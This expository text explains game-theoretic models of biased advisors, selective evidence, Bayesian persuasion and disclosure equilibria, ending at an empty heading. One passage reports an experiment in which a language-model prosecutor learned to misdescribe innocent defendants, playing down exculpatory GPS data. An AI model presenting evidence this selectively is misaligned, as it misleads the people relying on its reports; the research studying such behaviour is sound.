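Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, model an advisor of this kind. The state θ, here the size of the treatment's effect, can be any number, and the director starts with no idea what it is. He chooses an action a, here how much to spend. Each side's loss is the squared distance between a and the action that side would like best:

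director's loss = (a − (θ + M_R))²

surgeon's loss = (a − (θ + M_S))²

M_R and M_S are the personal preferences of the receiver (the director) and the sender (the surgeon), the fixed amounts that each adds to θ to reach their ideal level of spending. Both know the difference, M_S − M_R.

The surgeon has n trial results, which Haghtalab and colleagues call anecdotes. Each result equals θ plus independent random noise drawn from a distribution that both sides know. She may also know things about θ that she cannot pass on, such as conclusions from long experience. She must show exactly one result and cannot alter it. The director knows n, so the only question is which result she will pick.

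Suppose he expects the result she shows to exceed the true effect by δ on average. This average excess is the *bias* of her way of choosing. When he sees a result x, his best estimate of θ is x − δ, so he spends

a = x − δ + M_R.

The surgeon anticipates this. If θ_S is her own best estimate of the effect, she would like him to spend θ_S + M_S, and the result that would lead him to do so is

x = θ_S + δ + (M_S − M_R).

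The advisor therefore shows the trial closest to her target, which exceeds the bias the decision maker already corrects for by exactly the size of their disagreement. Once he realises this, he subtracts more, which gives her a reason to raise her target further.

If her file held trials at every possible value, this escalation would never stop. It stops because results become rarer further from the truth, so the trial closest to a distant target tends to fall short of it. Let r(δ) be the *offset*, meaning how far above θ_S she must aim for the result she finds to be too high by δ on average. An equilibrium then requires

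r(δ) − δ = M_S − M_R.

The left side is the average amount by which she falls short of her target, and the right side is the disagreement. When they are equal, the results she finds are too high by exactly the amount he subtracts. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the condition has a solution whenever the average size of the noise is finite. They look for equilibria in which only the distances between numbers matter, so if every trial result and her own estimate were five points higher, she would still pick the same trial.

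Even a slight disagreement leads the surgeon to show a result far from the truth. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and she has a hundred trials and knows the true value θ exactly. If she would spend 0.1 more than the director, she aims about 2.35 above θ and shows a result that is about 2.25 too high on average. If she would spend 1 more, she aims about 3.5 above θ and nearly always shows the largest result. Yet the closest of the hundred trials is typically only about 0.01 away from θ. As the disagreement grows without limit, her choice converges on the largest result, or on the smallest if she would spend less than the director. If the two agree exactly and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, there is an equilibrium in which she shows the trial closest to her own estimate.

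### What the bias costs them both

In equilibrium the director subtracts the right amount, so his estimate is correct on average and the surgeon does not raise his average spending at all. But his estimate is less precise than it could have been. His expected loss equals the variance of the result she shows, once he has corrected for its bias. Writing V for that variance and β for the bias she actually adopts, Haghtalab and colleagues show that the surgeon's own expected loss is

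V + [(β − δ) − (M_S − M_R)]².

If she takes his correction δ as fixed, she can eliminate the second term by making β larger than δ by M_S − M_R. Haghtalab and colleagues call this the *persuasion temptation*. In equilibrium β equals δ, so the second term remains (M_S − M_R)² and she gains nothing from the extra variance. Both would be better off if she showed a typical trial and he believed it was typical. But if he believed this and subtracted nothing, she would gain by showing a slightly higher one.

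How much precision they lose depends on the noise. The table compares normal noise with Laplace noise, which is also symmetric but has thicker tails, so extreme results are more common.

| What the director learns | Variance with normal noise | Variance with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| One trial picked at random | 1 | 2 |
| The largest of 100 trials | 0.18 | 1.63 |
| The average of all 100 trials | 0.01 | 0.02 |
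| The trial closest to the truth, out of 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The last row applies to a surgeon who knows the true effect. With normal noise, the largest of a hundred results is a much better guide than a random one, as Di Tillio and colleagues found, but its variance is 18 times that of the average of the whole file. With Laplace noise, the largest result is only slightly better than a random one, and the small gain comes from ruling out extremely low results. A bigger file does not help, because the variance of the largest Laplace result settles near 1.64 as the number of trials, n, grows. With normal noise, it shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to 1 / ln n.

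### Why a decision maker may prefer a friend who knows less

Now suppose the director can choose between two advisors: a friend who shares his preferences but has only a few trials, and an expert who has many trials but different preferences. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that his best choice depends on how the noise in the expert's trials is distributed. If the noise is normal, an expert with enough trials is the better choice however much she disagrees with him. If it is Laplace and the friend has at least two trials, then however many trials the expert has, there is a level of disagreement beyond which the director should choose the friend. They call this preference for like-minded sources *informational homophily*.

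For the Laplace case, the proof assumes that the friend knows the true effect and shows whichever of her trials is closest to it. With two trials, this gives a variance of 0.5, against about 1.6 for an expert who shows the largest of a hundred. A friend with only one trial would do worse than the expert, since a single Laplace result has a variance of 2. A friend who doesn't know the true effect can still do better than the expert if she has three trials and shows the middle one, which has a variance of 0.64.

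Even with normal noise, the expert may need a great many trials. A friend who has ten trials and shows the one closest to their average gives the director a variance of about 0.12. If the expert's preferences are strongly opposed to those of the director, the expert needs about a thousand trials to do as well.

The director has this preference because a trial from the tail of the distribution is less informative, so his spending tracks the true effect less closely when he sees one. He doesn't think the expert is dishonest, since neither advisor can lie and he knows exactly how each one chooses. He also relies on the expert's result just as much, since his spending moves one for one with whatever trial either advisor shows him. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people don't seek out or listen to experts from different backgrounds. Such people could be behaving sensibly,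 but that depends on how thick the tails are, which nobody can judge from a single anecdote.

### Binding herself to a rule

The surgeon's difficulty is that she chooses after seeing her file, when the director's correction is already fixed in his mind. *Commitment* removes it. If she can announce a rule for choosing before she sees the trials, and something holds her to it, he will correct for the bias of the rule she really uses. Then β equals δ whatever rule she picks, and her expected loss is always

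V + (M_S − M_R)².

The surgeon can't change the second term, so she chooses the rule with the smallest variance, which is also the best rule for the director. Their disagreement no longer affects her choice, so a surgeon who wants to spend ten times as much as the director does chooses the same rule as one who agrees with him completely.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when the file is large, the best rule is to show the trial closest to the advisor's own estimate, provided the noise has a single symmetric peak and thin enough tails, as normal and Laplace noise do. This trial is *representative evidence*. In the example with a hundred normal trials, a surgeon who knows the true effect would reduce the variance from 0.18 to 0.0003, and both sides would gain equally.

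But the most representative item is not always the most informative. Haghtalab and colleagues give a counterexample with three trials and uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2. The advisor knows only the trial results. Her best estimate is halfway between the lowest and the highest result, so the most representative trial is the middle one, which has a variance of 0.05. Always showing the highest result would reduce the variance to 0.0375, because with uniform noise the extreme results are more informative about the true effect. A rule that sometimes shows the middle result and sometimes the highest would reduce it slightly further, to about 0.036. So even an advisor who wants only to be as informative as possible may have good reason to commit to a biased rule.

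One example of commitment in *Communicating with Anecdotes* is a newspaper that always selects an unbiased set of facts because its readers would punish it if it didn't. A later section covers whether a reputation can take the place of commitment.

### A truthful investigation that steers the judge

Commitment does not necessarily make advisors candid, as the best-known model of commitment shows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

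She chooses an investigation, which includes whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows what she has chosen, and the law requires her to report the full outcome. If she investigates nothing, he acquits everyone. If her investigation always uncovers the truth, he convicts the guilty 30 per cent. She does best with an investigation that has two possible outcomes, "guilty" and "innocent", and these chances:

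| Outcome | If the defendant is guilty | If the defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 1 | 3/7 |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 4/7 |

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty get the outcome "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore sees 60 "guilty" reports, half of which are correct. After each one, he puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. Otherwise she could make the test slightly stricter.) He convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though he knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

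Every report is truthful, and the judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. He reasons correctly but gains nothing from the reports. He reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. He would have been right just as often if he had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

She steered him by deciding how much anyone, including herself, would find out. None of the terms for misconduct fits this. She did not lie. She showed all the evidence she had, so she neither withheld anything nor manipulated him in the sense defined earlier. She also did not deceive him in Sobel's sense, because once the result was in, she had no other message to send.

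Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best investigation with a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. An investigation splits the judge's initial belief of 0.3 into several possible later beliefs, and Bayes' rule requires only that these average out to 0.3. If there are two later beliefs, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at 0.3, of the straight line joining their points on the graph. The highest such line runs from belief 0, where the payoff is 0, to belief 0.5, where it is 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The judge is therefore certain of innocence when he acquits, because any remaining suspicion would not help the prosecutor in a case that ends in acquittal anyway. He is only just willing to convict when he does so, because if the proof were stronger, fewer innocent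 defendants could be convicted along with the guilty ones.

There is a limit to how often the prosecutor can falsely report guilt and still be believed. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, express such limits as *trust constraints*. In their model, all states are equally likely and the decision maker tries to guess the true one. He must be at least as likely to guess a given state when it is true as when any other state is true, or he would do better to guess something else. Conversely, they prove that an advisor who can commit can bring about any pattern of guesses that meets these constraints. When the states are not equally likely, each side of the comparison must be weighted by the probability of its state. For the prosecutor, true reports of guilt have a probability of 0.3 × 1, and false ones 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3, so she could not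 make false reports any more often without losing the judge's trust. This is trust as reliance, since the judge knows her motives.

Working so close to the limit is risky if the prosecutor is wrong about the judge's initial belief. If that belief were 0.29, a "guilty" outcome would raise it only to 0.488, and he would acquit everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows the prior probability of guilt and looks for investigations that work without it.

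### Why commitment makes one advisor candid and not the other

Because the decision maker reasons correctly, neither the surgeon nor the prosecutor can shift his average belief, but they benefit differently from how his beliefs vary around that average. The surgeon wants the director's spending to follow the true effect, so any uncertainty she leaves him with makes her worse off. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts once his belief in guilt reaches a threshold. She therefore gains by leaving his belief exactly at that threshold in as many cases as possible.

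The ability to design evidence, which the prosecutor has, would not by itself make the surgeon withhold information. She picks from results that already exist, but if she could design any test, her expected loss would be the variance that remained after the test plus (M_S − M_R)², so she would choose a test that settled the question. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through a similar case, in which a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the socially best policy ω, and the lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed position more extreme than any the politician could choose. The lobbyist does best to commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below, however extreme ω* is. In this model, a committed advisor withholds information because she and the decision maker disagree about how strongly the policy should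 respond to the facts.

Commitment can also help an advisor who cannot design her evidence, without making what she shows any more representative. Suppose the prosecutor has one incriminating item on every defendant and, for each innocent defendant, also one item that clears him. She may show the judge only one item per defendant. If she can commit to showing the clearing item for 4/7 of the innocent defendants and the incriminating item for everyone else, the judge faces the same odds as before and again convicts 60 out of 100. If she cannot commit, she will want to show the incriminating item every time, so the judge learns nothing from it and acquits everyone.

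Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, ran a version of this in prose, with language models as the prosecutor and the judge. Each case file held one key item that proved guilt or innocence and two ambiguous items, and the prosecutor decided how to present them. To imitate commitment, Li and colleagues told the judge which styles of presentation the prosecutor used and with what probability. They then revised both models' instructions over several rounds, moving each model towards its best response to the other. The prosecutor came to describe guilty defendants truthfully but innocent ones only some of the time, much as the theory predicts. In one case it acknowledged security footage that placed the defendant near his home at the time of the crime. In another it played down GPS data that put the defendant far from the scene, and relied on partial fingerprints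 and a witness who had seen someone from a distance. However, commitment is essential in the theory, yet the prosecutor misdescribed innocent defendants about as often when the information about its style was left out. Li and colleagues suggest that a concern for credibility may have taken the place of commitment. The prosecutor could also interpret the evidence misleadingly, so the experiment only loosely tests a theory about truthful reports.

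### How much commitment does the prosecutor need?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chooses and that the prosecutor reports its outcome in full. They show that the second assumption is unnecessary if the prosecutor's evidence is verifiable, because unravelling then leads her to disclose the result. They also list settings where the first assumption is reasonable. For example, the major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling any patients.

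Registering a trial does not stop a company from running further trials and hiding the disappointing ones. Dai and colleagues model an advisor who commits to one public experiment but can secretly run more. They cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to submit results. Only 41 per cent of the trials met the one-year deadline.

Being able to run follow-up tests in secret does not always undermine the advisor. If the judge knows exactly how many more tests the prosecutor could run, she can run that many uninformative ones and show him all of them, which proves that she has hidden nothing. If he does not know, the outcome depends on whether she would be tempted to test further in secret. In the original example she would not be, because the judge already convicts after the outcome "guilty" and is certain of innocence after "innocent",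 so no further evidence could help her.

A third verdict changes this. Suppose the judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, convicts on a lesser charge if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and convicts on the full charge if it is above 2/3. These verdicts are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the prosecutor. With 30 guilty defendants out of 100, her best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 and for 60 of the innocent. The judge then puts the probability of guilt at 1/3 for each of these 90 defendants and convicts them all on the lesser charge. But the prosecutor has an incentive to run a conclusive test in secret and show him the result only if it proves guilt, because a conviction on the full charge is worth 3 to her instead of 2. If he suspects this, his belief falls below 1/3 whenever she shows him nothing further, and he acquits. In the result of Dai and colleagues described earlier, this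 temptation can keep an advisor from doing as well as she would with full commitment.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable conclusion for the advisor, although she commits to nothing in their model. She runs all her tests privately and shows whichever results she likes, and the decision maker does not know how many tests she could run. She can still do as well as with full commitment, provided that she can always run at least one test and the decision maker can punish unexpected reports. She repeats a single test as often as she can and shows the best result, as the consultant did with her forty trials, but she makes the test strict enough that this result is still persuasive after the decision maker discounts it for being selected.

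The prosecutor can do the same. Suppose that after each test she has an even chance of being able to run another. She uses a test that always flags the guilty and flags an innocent defendant with probability 3/11, or 27 per cent, instead of the 43 per cent in the original investigation. Repeated attempts raise the share of innocent defendants with at least one positive result to 3/7, which is the original 43 per cent. If she had run only one test, a positive result would imply a 61 per cent chance of guilt. The judge knows she may have run several, so he puts the chance at 50 per cent and convicts 60 defendants out of 100, as before.

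The two papers disagree about cases like the one with three verdicts because they differ in what the judge may believe after a report he did not expect. The main result of Arieli and Stewart places no restriction on these beliefs, so he could acquit even after unexpected proof of guilt, and this threat keeps the prosecutor from running the secret conclusive test. Dai and colleagues do not let him disregard proof in this way. Arieli and Stewart also consider a version in which his beliefs must be consistent with whatever she shows him. If an advisor's payoff depends only on the verdict, the condition they need in this version is equivalent to the one in Dai and colleagues. The prosecutor meets it with two verdicts but not with three.

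## How can a biased advisor make selected evidence look complete?

A director with time to look at only one trial knows he is seeing a selection. Now suppose the manufacturer's consultant can show him as much of her file as she likes, and he doesn't know how much is in it. An honest advisor would show him everything, including any evidence against the treatment, so a report with no unfavourable evidence would look suspicious. The consultant may therefore do better to include some of it.

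### Arguments on both sides

Advertisers sometimes disclose weaknesses in their own products. One advertisement for the software dBase IV stated that it cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. Dziuda (2011), in *Strategic argumentation*, explains such disclosures with a model in which an advisor holds a set of arguments, each favouring one of two alternatives. The advisor can prove any argument she discloses, but not that she has disclosed them all. The decision maker also doesn't know whether she is biased. In every equilibrium, a biased advisor gives arguments both for and against the alternative she prefers. The opposing arguments do not influence the decision maker, and she can persuade him only by giving enough arguments in favour.

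An earlier version, *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006), sets out the reasoning in detail. An honest advisor discloses everything, while a biased one wants the treatment adopted whatever its merits. The decision maker adopts the treatment if he expects the share of all existing arguments that favour it to reach some threshold. The biased advisor doesn't know this threshold, so she tries to make his estimate of the share as high as possible.

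Suppose there can be up to 100 arguments in all, and every combination of arguments for and against is equally likely. The consultant has 30 arguments for the treatment, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 70 against it. The director thinks there is a 50% chance that the consultant is honest.

All reports with 30 favourable arguments must lead the director to the same estimate, as long as the number of opposing arguments stays below some limit λ. If biased advisors never gave opposing arguments, a report with 30 arguments for and one against could come only from an honest advisor. The director would take it at face value and put the share at 30/31, or 97 per cent, so every biased advisor with 30 favourable arguments would want to add an opposing one. If instead a few opposing arguments always led to a higher estimate than none, biased advisors who had any would include some. Only an advisor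 who had none would then send a purely favourable report, and the director would believe it completely, which contradicts the assumption that it led to a lower estimate.

Only honest advisors send reports above the limit, so the director takes those reports at face value. His estimate just below the limit must match his estimate just above it. If it were lower, biased advisors would send reports above the limit instead. It cannot be higher, because any hidden arguments count against the treatment. His estimate for every report up to the limit is therefore 30 / (30 + λ). By Bayes' rule, it must also equal the average true share among the advisors who send such reports, who are all the biased advisors and the honest ones with at most λ opposing arguments. In the example, both conditions hold when λ is about 22, which gives an estimate of 0.57.

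The director ignores the opposing arguments in these reports because they have two effects that cancel out. Fewer opposing arguments mean a better treatment if the advisor is honest, but more hidden arguments if she is biased. The effects cancel exactly only if the biased advisors with the most to hide send the most one-sided reports. A biased advisor with 30 arguments against the treatment reports 17 or 18 of them, one with 50 reports about 7, and one with 70 reports none. One with 22 or fewer has no reason to hide any.

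The favourable arguments influence the director because both kinds of advisor disclose all of them. If he saw 10 favourable arguments, he would estimate the favourable share of all arguments at 0.31. If he saw 50, his estimate would be 0.74. A director who adopts only if he expects at least half of the arguments to be favourable would need to see about 23 favourable ones.

The director can misjudge the share of arguments that favor a treatment whether the advisor is biased or honest. If a biased advisor has 30 arguments for and 50 against, the true share is 0.38 but the director estimates 0.57, so with a threshold of one half he adopts a treatment he should refuse. If an honest advisor has 30 for and 5 against, the true share is 0.86 but the director again estimates 0.57. With a threshold of 0.7, he refuses a treatment that both kinds of advisor would want him to adopt, and that he would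 want too if he knew the true share. Dziuda calls this a "skeptic mistake". The director does not suspect an honest advisor with 30 arguments on each side, because no biased advisor would send such a balanced report.

These results describe equilibria in which a small change in the report changes the estimate only slightly. Other equilibria exist, but Dziuda shows that they convey less information. If concealing arguments makes the advisor even slightly worse off, only the equilibrium described here remains.

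### Why expecting honesty makes her exaggerate more

The limit λ depends on how likely the director thinks it is that the advisor is honest. With 30 favourable arguments, the results are:

| Chance that she is honest | Most opposing arguments a biased advisor gives | Largest unfavourable share of her report | Director's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 48% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 22 | 43% | 0.57 |
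| 90% | 12 | 29% | 0.71 |

When most advisors are honest, a report with few opposing arguments probably means that few exist, so the director responds favorably to it. A biased advisor exploits this by sending more one-sided reports, and she gains when the director is more inclined to believe she is honest. He still does better overall because he meets biased advisors less often.

Dziuda's model covers a single encounter, so trust here means a belief in the honesty of advisors as a group. Her example is a financial advisor who secretly favours an investment that few other advisors have reason to promote. Investors don't suspect the advisor of that bias, so she can mention very few of the investment's drawbacks and still persuade them.

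Sometimes the director doesn't know which way an advisor might be biased. For example, a scientist who compares two drugs may have taken money from either manufacturer. In this version of the model, a long report that favours one drug reveals the direction of any bias, and the director can again count the arguments on that side. But a short report could come from a scientist who is hiding evidence against either drug, so the director ignores it.

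### Data trimmed to fit a better state

Dziuda's biased advisor can pass for an honest one because some advisors are honest. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows that an advisor can also make selected evidence look complete when every advisor is trying to persuade. The advisor has a data set so large that chance has almost no effect on the proportions of its results. She can drop results but cannot alter or add any. The decision maker knows how often each kind of result occurs in each state, but not how much data the advisor collected. In the equilibrium that Gao studies, the advisor either shows everything or drops results until the rest have the proportions that a better state would have produced. Gao calls this an *imitation strategy*.

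Suppose that 70 per cent of patients do well if the treatment works and 40 per cent do well if it does not. The treatment is equally likely to work or not, and the consultant is equally likely to have results from 571 or 1,000 patients. If the treatment does not work and she has 1,000 results, 400 are good and 600 are bad. She reports all the good results but only 171 of the bad ones, so about 70 per cent of the 571 results in her report are good. An honest advisor with a working treatment and the smaller sample would have the same report.

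At face value, the report is overwhelming evidence for the treatment. In random samples of 571 patients given a useless treatment, the share who did well would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 40 per cent, so 70 per cent would be some 15 standard deviations too high. But the director knows that the report could come from either of two equally likely advisors, so he believes that the treatment works with probability one half. All four cases are equally likely:

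| Treatment | Results she has | Results she shows | Belief if he saw everything | Belief in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 700 good, 300 bad | All | 1 | 1 |
| Works | 400 good, 171 bad | All | 1 | 1/2 |
| Does not work | 400 good, 600 bad | 400 good, 171 bad | 0 | 1/2 |
| Does not work | 228 good, 343 bad | All | 0 | 0 |

The advisor with a useless treatment and a large sample gains what the advisor with a working treatment and a small sample loses. The second advisor has hidden nothing, but she cannot prove it, and the director is right to doubt her given what he knows. Gao finds more generally that no advisor who shows everything does better than she would if the decision maker could see her whole data set, and some do worse.

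To imitate a sample, an advisor needs a fixed multiple of its size, which Gao calls the *distinguishability factor*. The factor is the largest ratio, among all kinds of result, of the frequency in the better state to the frequency in the worse one. Here it is 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, so an advisor with a useless treatment would need 1,750 results to imitate the honest sample of 1,000, and nobody has that many. The advisor in the last row could trim her results to 228 good and 98 bad, but the director knows that no complete sample has only 326 results.

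If samples can be of any size up to a maximum, a larger report is more convincing because it is harder to imitate. In one of Gao's examples, the factor is 1.5 and sample sizes cluster around half of the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 3,000 results and the two states are equally likely. The director can judge reports with the good state's proportions only by their size. His belief that the state is good would be 0.31 if such a report had fewer than 1,000 results and 0.57 if it had 1,500. He would be certain if it had 2,000 or more.

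Gao points out that nobody could detect the omissions from the proportions of the published data alone. To suspect them, a reader needs some idea of how much data the advisor ought to have. If the director knew that the consultant had 1,000 results, he could tell from a report of 571 that she had dropped 429, and the imitation would fail.

Dziuda's model also depends on the director's uncertainty about how many arguments exist. He learns more as he becomes surer of the number, and if he knows it exactly, he learns everything. He may therefore prefer an advisor who has gathered fewer arguments, because he can better estimate how many she is hiding. This preference is reasonable only if the smaller collection is still fairly representative and the advisor is likely enough to be biased. Dziuda suggests that a newspaper with few reporters, which covers only the main news, may have less room to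 manipulate its readers than one with a large staff.

### Does she need to keep the bad results?

In the worked example, the advisor didn't need to include her bad results. If every advisor showed only her good results, the director would count 700, 400 or 228 of them and form the same beliefs as before. Gao finds that when there are only two states, keeping bad results doesn't hurt the advisor but may not help her either.

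When there are three possible states, including some unfavourable results can make a report more persuasive. In Gao's example, a program that predicts rain may be good, middling or poor. The good program correctly forecasts a dry day 60 per cent of the time, and the other two 40 per cent of the time. The good and poor programs each miss rain on 10 per cent of days, and the middling one on only 5 per cent.

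Suppose a seller has 900 days of results from a poor program, including 360 correct dry forecasts and 90 days of missed rain. She can trim them to match a good program's 600-day record, which has 360 correct dry forecasts and 60 days of missed rain. A seller with 900 days from a middling program cannot produce the same report, because she has 360 correct dry forecasts but only 45 days of missed rain. If the first seller left out all her days of missed rain, the buyer would have to consider that the program might be middling, which would lower his estimate. If she kept all 90, her report would no longer match a good program's record.

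A seller with a poor program can do better than a seller with a middling program and the same amount of data. If each has 900 days of results, the seller with the poor program can imitate 600 days from a good program, while the other can imitate only 450.

### Choosing among equilibria

Games of this kind usually have several equilibria, and their predictions depend on how the decision maker would interpret a report that nobody is supposed to send. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, propose a way to choose. Their advisor can disclose all or part of her evidence and always wants the highest possible response. The decision maker wants to match his response to what her full evidence justifies. A *truth-leaning equilibrium* meets two further conditions:

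- If showing all her evidence is among the advisor's best options, she does so.
- If the decision maker receives a report that he did not expect, he takes it to be all the evidence she has.

The first condition reflects the advisor's very slight preference for telling the whole truth. The second reflects a very small chance that she shows all her evidence regardless of her interests, perhaps because she attached a document by mistake.

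These conditions rule out the equilibrium in which every advisor shows only good results. In that equilibrium, a report with 400 good results and 171 bad ones would be unexpected, so the director would take it as complete and conclude that the treatment works. Both advisors with 400 good results would then send that report. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, advisors use the imitation strategy and leave the bad results in.

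Hart and colleagues give an example in which the choice of equilibrium also changes the outcome. A professor is negotiating her salary with a dean who wants to pay her what she is worth, in the light of any letters she has from journals about her papers. There are four possibilities:

| Letters she has | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| A rejection | 25% | 30 |
| An acceptance | 20% | 102 |
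| One of each | 5% | 42 |

In one equilibrium, no professor shows any letters and the dean pays everyone the average, 60. This works only if he would think a professor who showed an acceptance was at least 70 per cent likely to be hiding a rejection, although only a fifth of the professors with an acceptance also have a rejection. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, he would assume that a professor who unexpectedly showed an acceptance had no rejection, and would pay her 102, so professors would start to show their acceptances. A professor with one letter of each kind then hides her rejection, and the dean pays 90 to anyone who shows an acceptance and 50 to everyone else.

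### Could the decision maker do better by promising his response?

Hart and colleagues prove that a decision maker in an evidence game cannot do better by committing in advance to a response to each report than he does in a truth-leaning equilibrium. This remains the main result in the published version, *Evidence games* (2017). Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, by contrast, gained from being able to commit.

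The data example shows why. Suppose the hospital's spending on the treatment rises with the director's belief that it works. He would like to spend less when the consultant has 400 good results and 600 bad ones than when she has 400 and 171. But she can always turn the first sample into the second by hiding 429 bad results. To get her to show all 1,000 results, he would have to promise at least as much spending as for the smaller sample, although the full evidence justifies less. His best policy is to spend the same amount in both cases, the amount that a belief of one half justifies, as he does in equilibrium. More generally, he can treat an advisor differently from one whose evidence she could imitate only if the advisor with more evidence also deserves the better response.

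The proof requires that every advisor want the highest possible response, whatever her evidence. Hart and colleagues show how commitment can help when some advisors don't. Suppose a professor is equally likely to have no evidence and a value of 60, or a rejection letter and a value of 30. A professor with a rejection wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties she dislikes. Without commitment, nobody discloses anything and the dean pays 45. If he can commit to paying 30 for a rejection and 75 for no evidence, the professor with the rejection shows it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then overpays the professor with no evidence by 15 and pays the other correctly, instead of being wrong by 15 about both. The proof also covers only promises of one definite response to each report, not promises to choose at random.

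Hart and colleagues apply their result to a suspect's right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. In the model's equilibrium, the decision maker does draw unfavourable conclusions from silence, and could not do better by announcing a policy in advance, so they argue that courts should be free to do the same. They evaluate a rule only by how closely the court's response fits the defendant's evidence, which leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to speak.

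### Would advisors abandon the equilibrium together?

Truth-leaning assumes that advisors lean slightly towards honesty, which a sceptic might reject. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) use a test that doesn't need this assumption. They imagine that advisors with certain kinds of evidence could jointly announce a change in what they show. The announcement is credible if nobody outside the group is both able and willing to join in. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no credible announcement would make every member of the group better off once the decision maker understood who belonged to it.

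The equilibrium in which the dean pays everyone 60 fails this test. Professors with an acceptance letter, including those who also have a rejection, could announce that they will show it. Nobody else has one to show, so the dean would pay each of them 90, and they would all gain.

Gieczewski and Titova prove that in evidence games every truth-leaning outcome is coalition-proof. Gao had already found that the imitation equilibrium's outcome is the only one that passes a closely related test. These results support the choice of equilibrium from the advisor's side, and the result about commitment supports it from the decision maker's.

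The support does not extend to every disclosure game. In one example, a centrist politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for a voter, and each is equally likely to be better. She can reveal which one is better or stay silent, and she wants only to be re-elected. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from re-electing her.

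In the equilibrium that is best for the voter, he learns the truth and the incumbent loses in every case. This requires him to treat her silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, even though she has the same reason to be silent in either case. She could credibly announce that she will say nothing whatever the truth is, and in the only coalition-proof outcome she does stay silent and wins.

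The politician gains from the voter's uncertainty, while an advisor in an evidence game always wants to move belief in one direction. Gieczewski and Titova's proof uses *betweenness*, the property that the advisor's payoff from a mixture of two beliefs lies between her payoffs from each. The consultant's payoff has this property if her fee rises with the director's belief, but the politician's does not. Without betweenness or some other suitable condition, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist, even with only three kinds of advisor.

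### How much unfavourable evidence will she show?

Dziuda and Gao make different predictions about the share of unfavourable evidence in a biased advisor's report. In Dziuda's model, the share can be anything from zero to a ceiling, which was 43 per cent in the example with even odds. The ceiling falls as the decision maker expects more honesty. In Gao's model, an imitator shows the share that the better state would naturally produce, which was 30 per cent in the worked example. If a working treatment helped 90 per cent of patients, the consultant would keep 400 good results and only 44 bad ones, and the unfavourable share would fall to 10 per cent.

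Hart and colleagues do not predict any particular share, because their general result covers many kinds of evidence. The professor with one acceptance and one rejection hides the rejection. Showing both letters would earn her only 42, while showing just the acceptance makes her look like a professor who has no other letter.

Gao observes that biased advisors in Dziuda's model show opposing arguments only because honest advisors exist. But in the 2006 manuscript, a very small number of honest advisors is enough to sustain this behaviour. As honest advisors become rarer, the limit on opposing arguments rises, towards 28 in the example with 30 arguments in favour.

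Jiang shows that advisors may include unfavourable evidence even if none of them is honest by nature. In the truth-leaning equilibrium of the hedge-fund example, a manager who can cut off the start of her record sometimes leaves early losses in. Suppose every manager whose record looked bad no matter where it started showed no record. Investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more losses than gains would prefer to show everything. Some managers therefore show more losses than they need to. The model predicts that records will often include losses the manager could have removed, but it doesn't predict a fixed share of losses, because the extra losses don't change investors' beliefs.

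In Dziuda's model, a biased advisor gains nothing by giving some opposing arguments instead of none, because the decision maker's estimate is the same either way. This seems to conflict with marketing research, which usually finds that two-sided messages are more persuasive. Dziuda suggests that a few naive decision makers who take reports at face value could explain the difference. Their presence would make one-sided reports more tempting for biased advisors, so a decision maker who reasons correctly would trust two-sided reports more.

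## Does admitting weaknesses win trust, and what does a misleading truth cost once discovered?

Suppose the consultant tells the director that the treatment is expensive and stings, hoping the admission will make him believe the rest. In Dziuda's theory of partial admission, this would gain her nothing, because a decision maker who reasons correctly ignores the opposing points in such a report. Communication researchers have tested whether such admissions persuade real audiences. They compare how far two versions of a message shift people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour: a *one-sided* version with only the speaker's case and a *two-sided* version that also mentions points against it.

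### Two-sided messages

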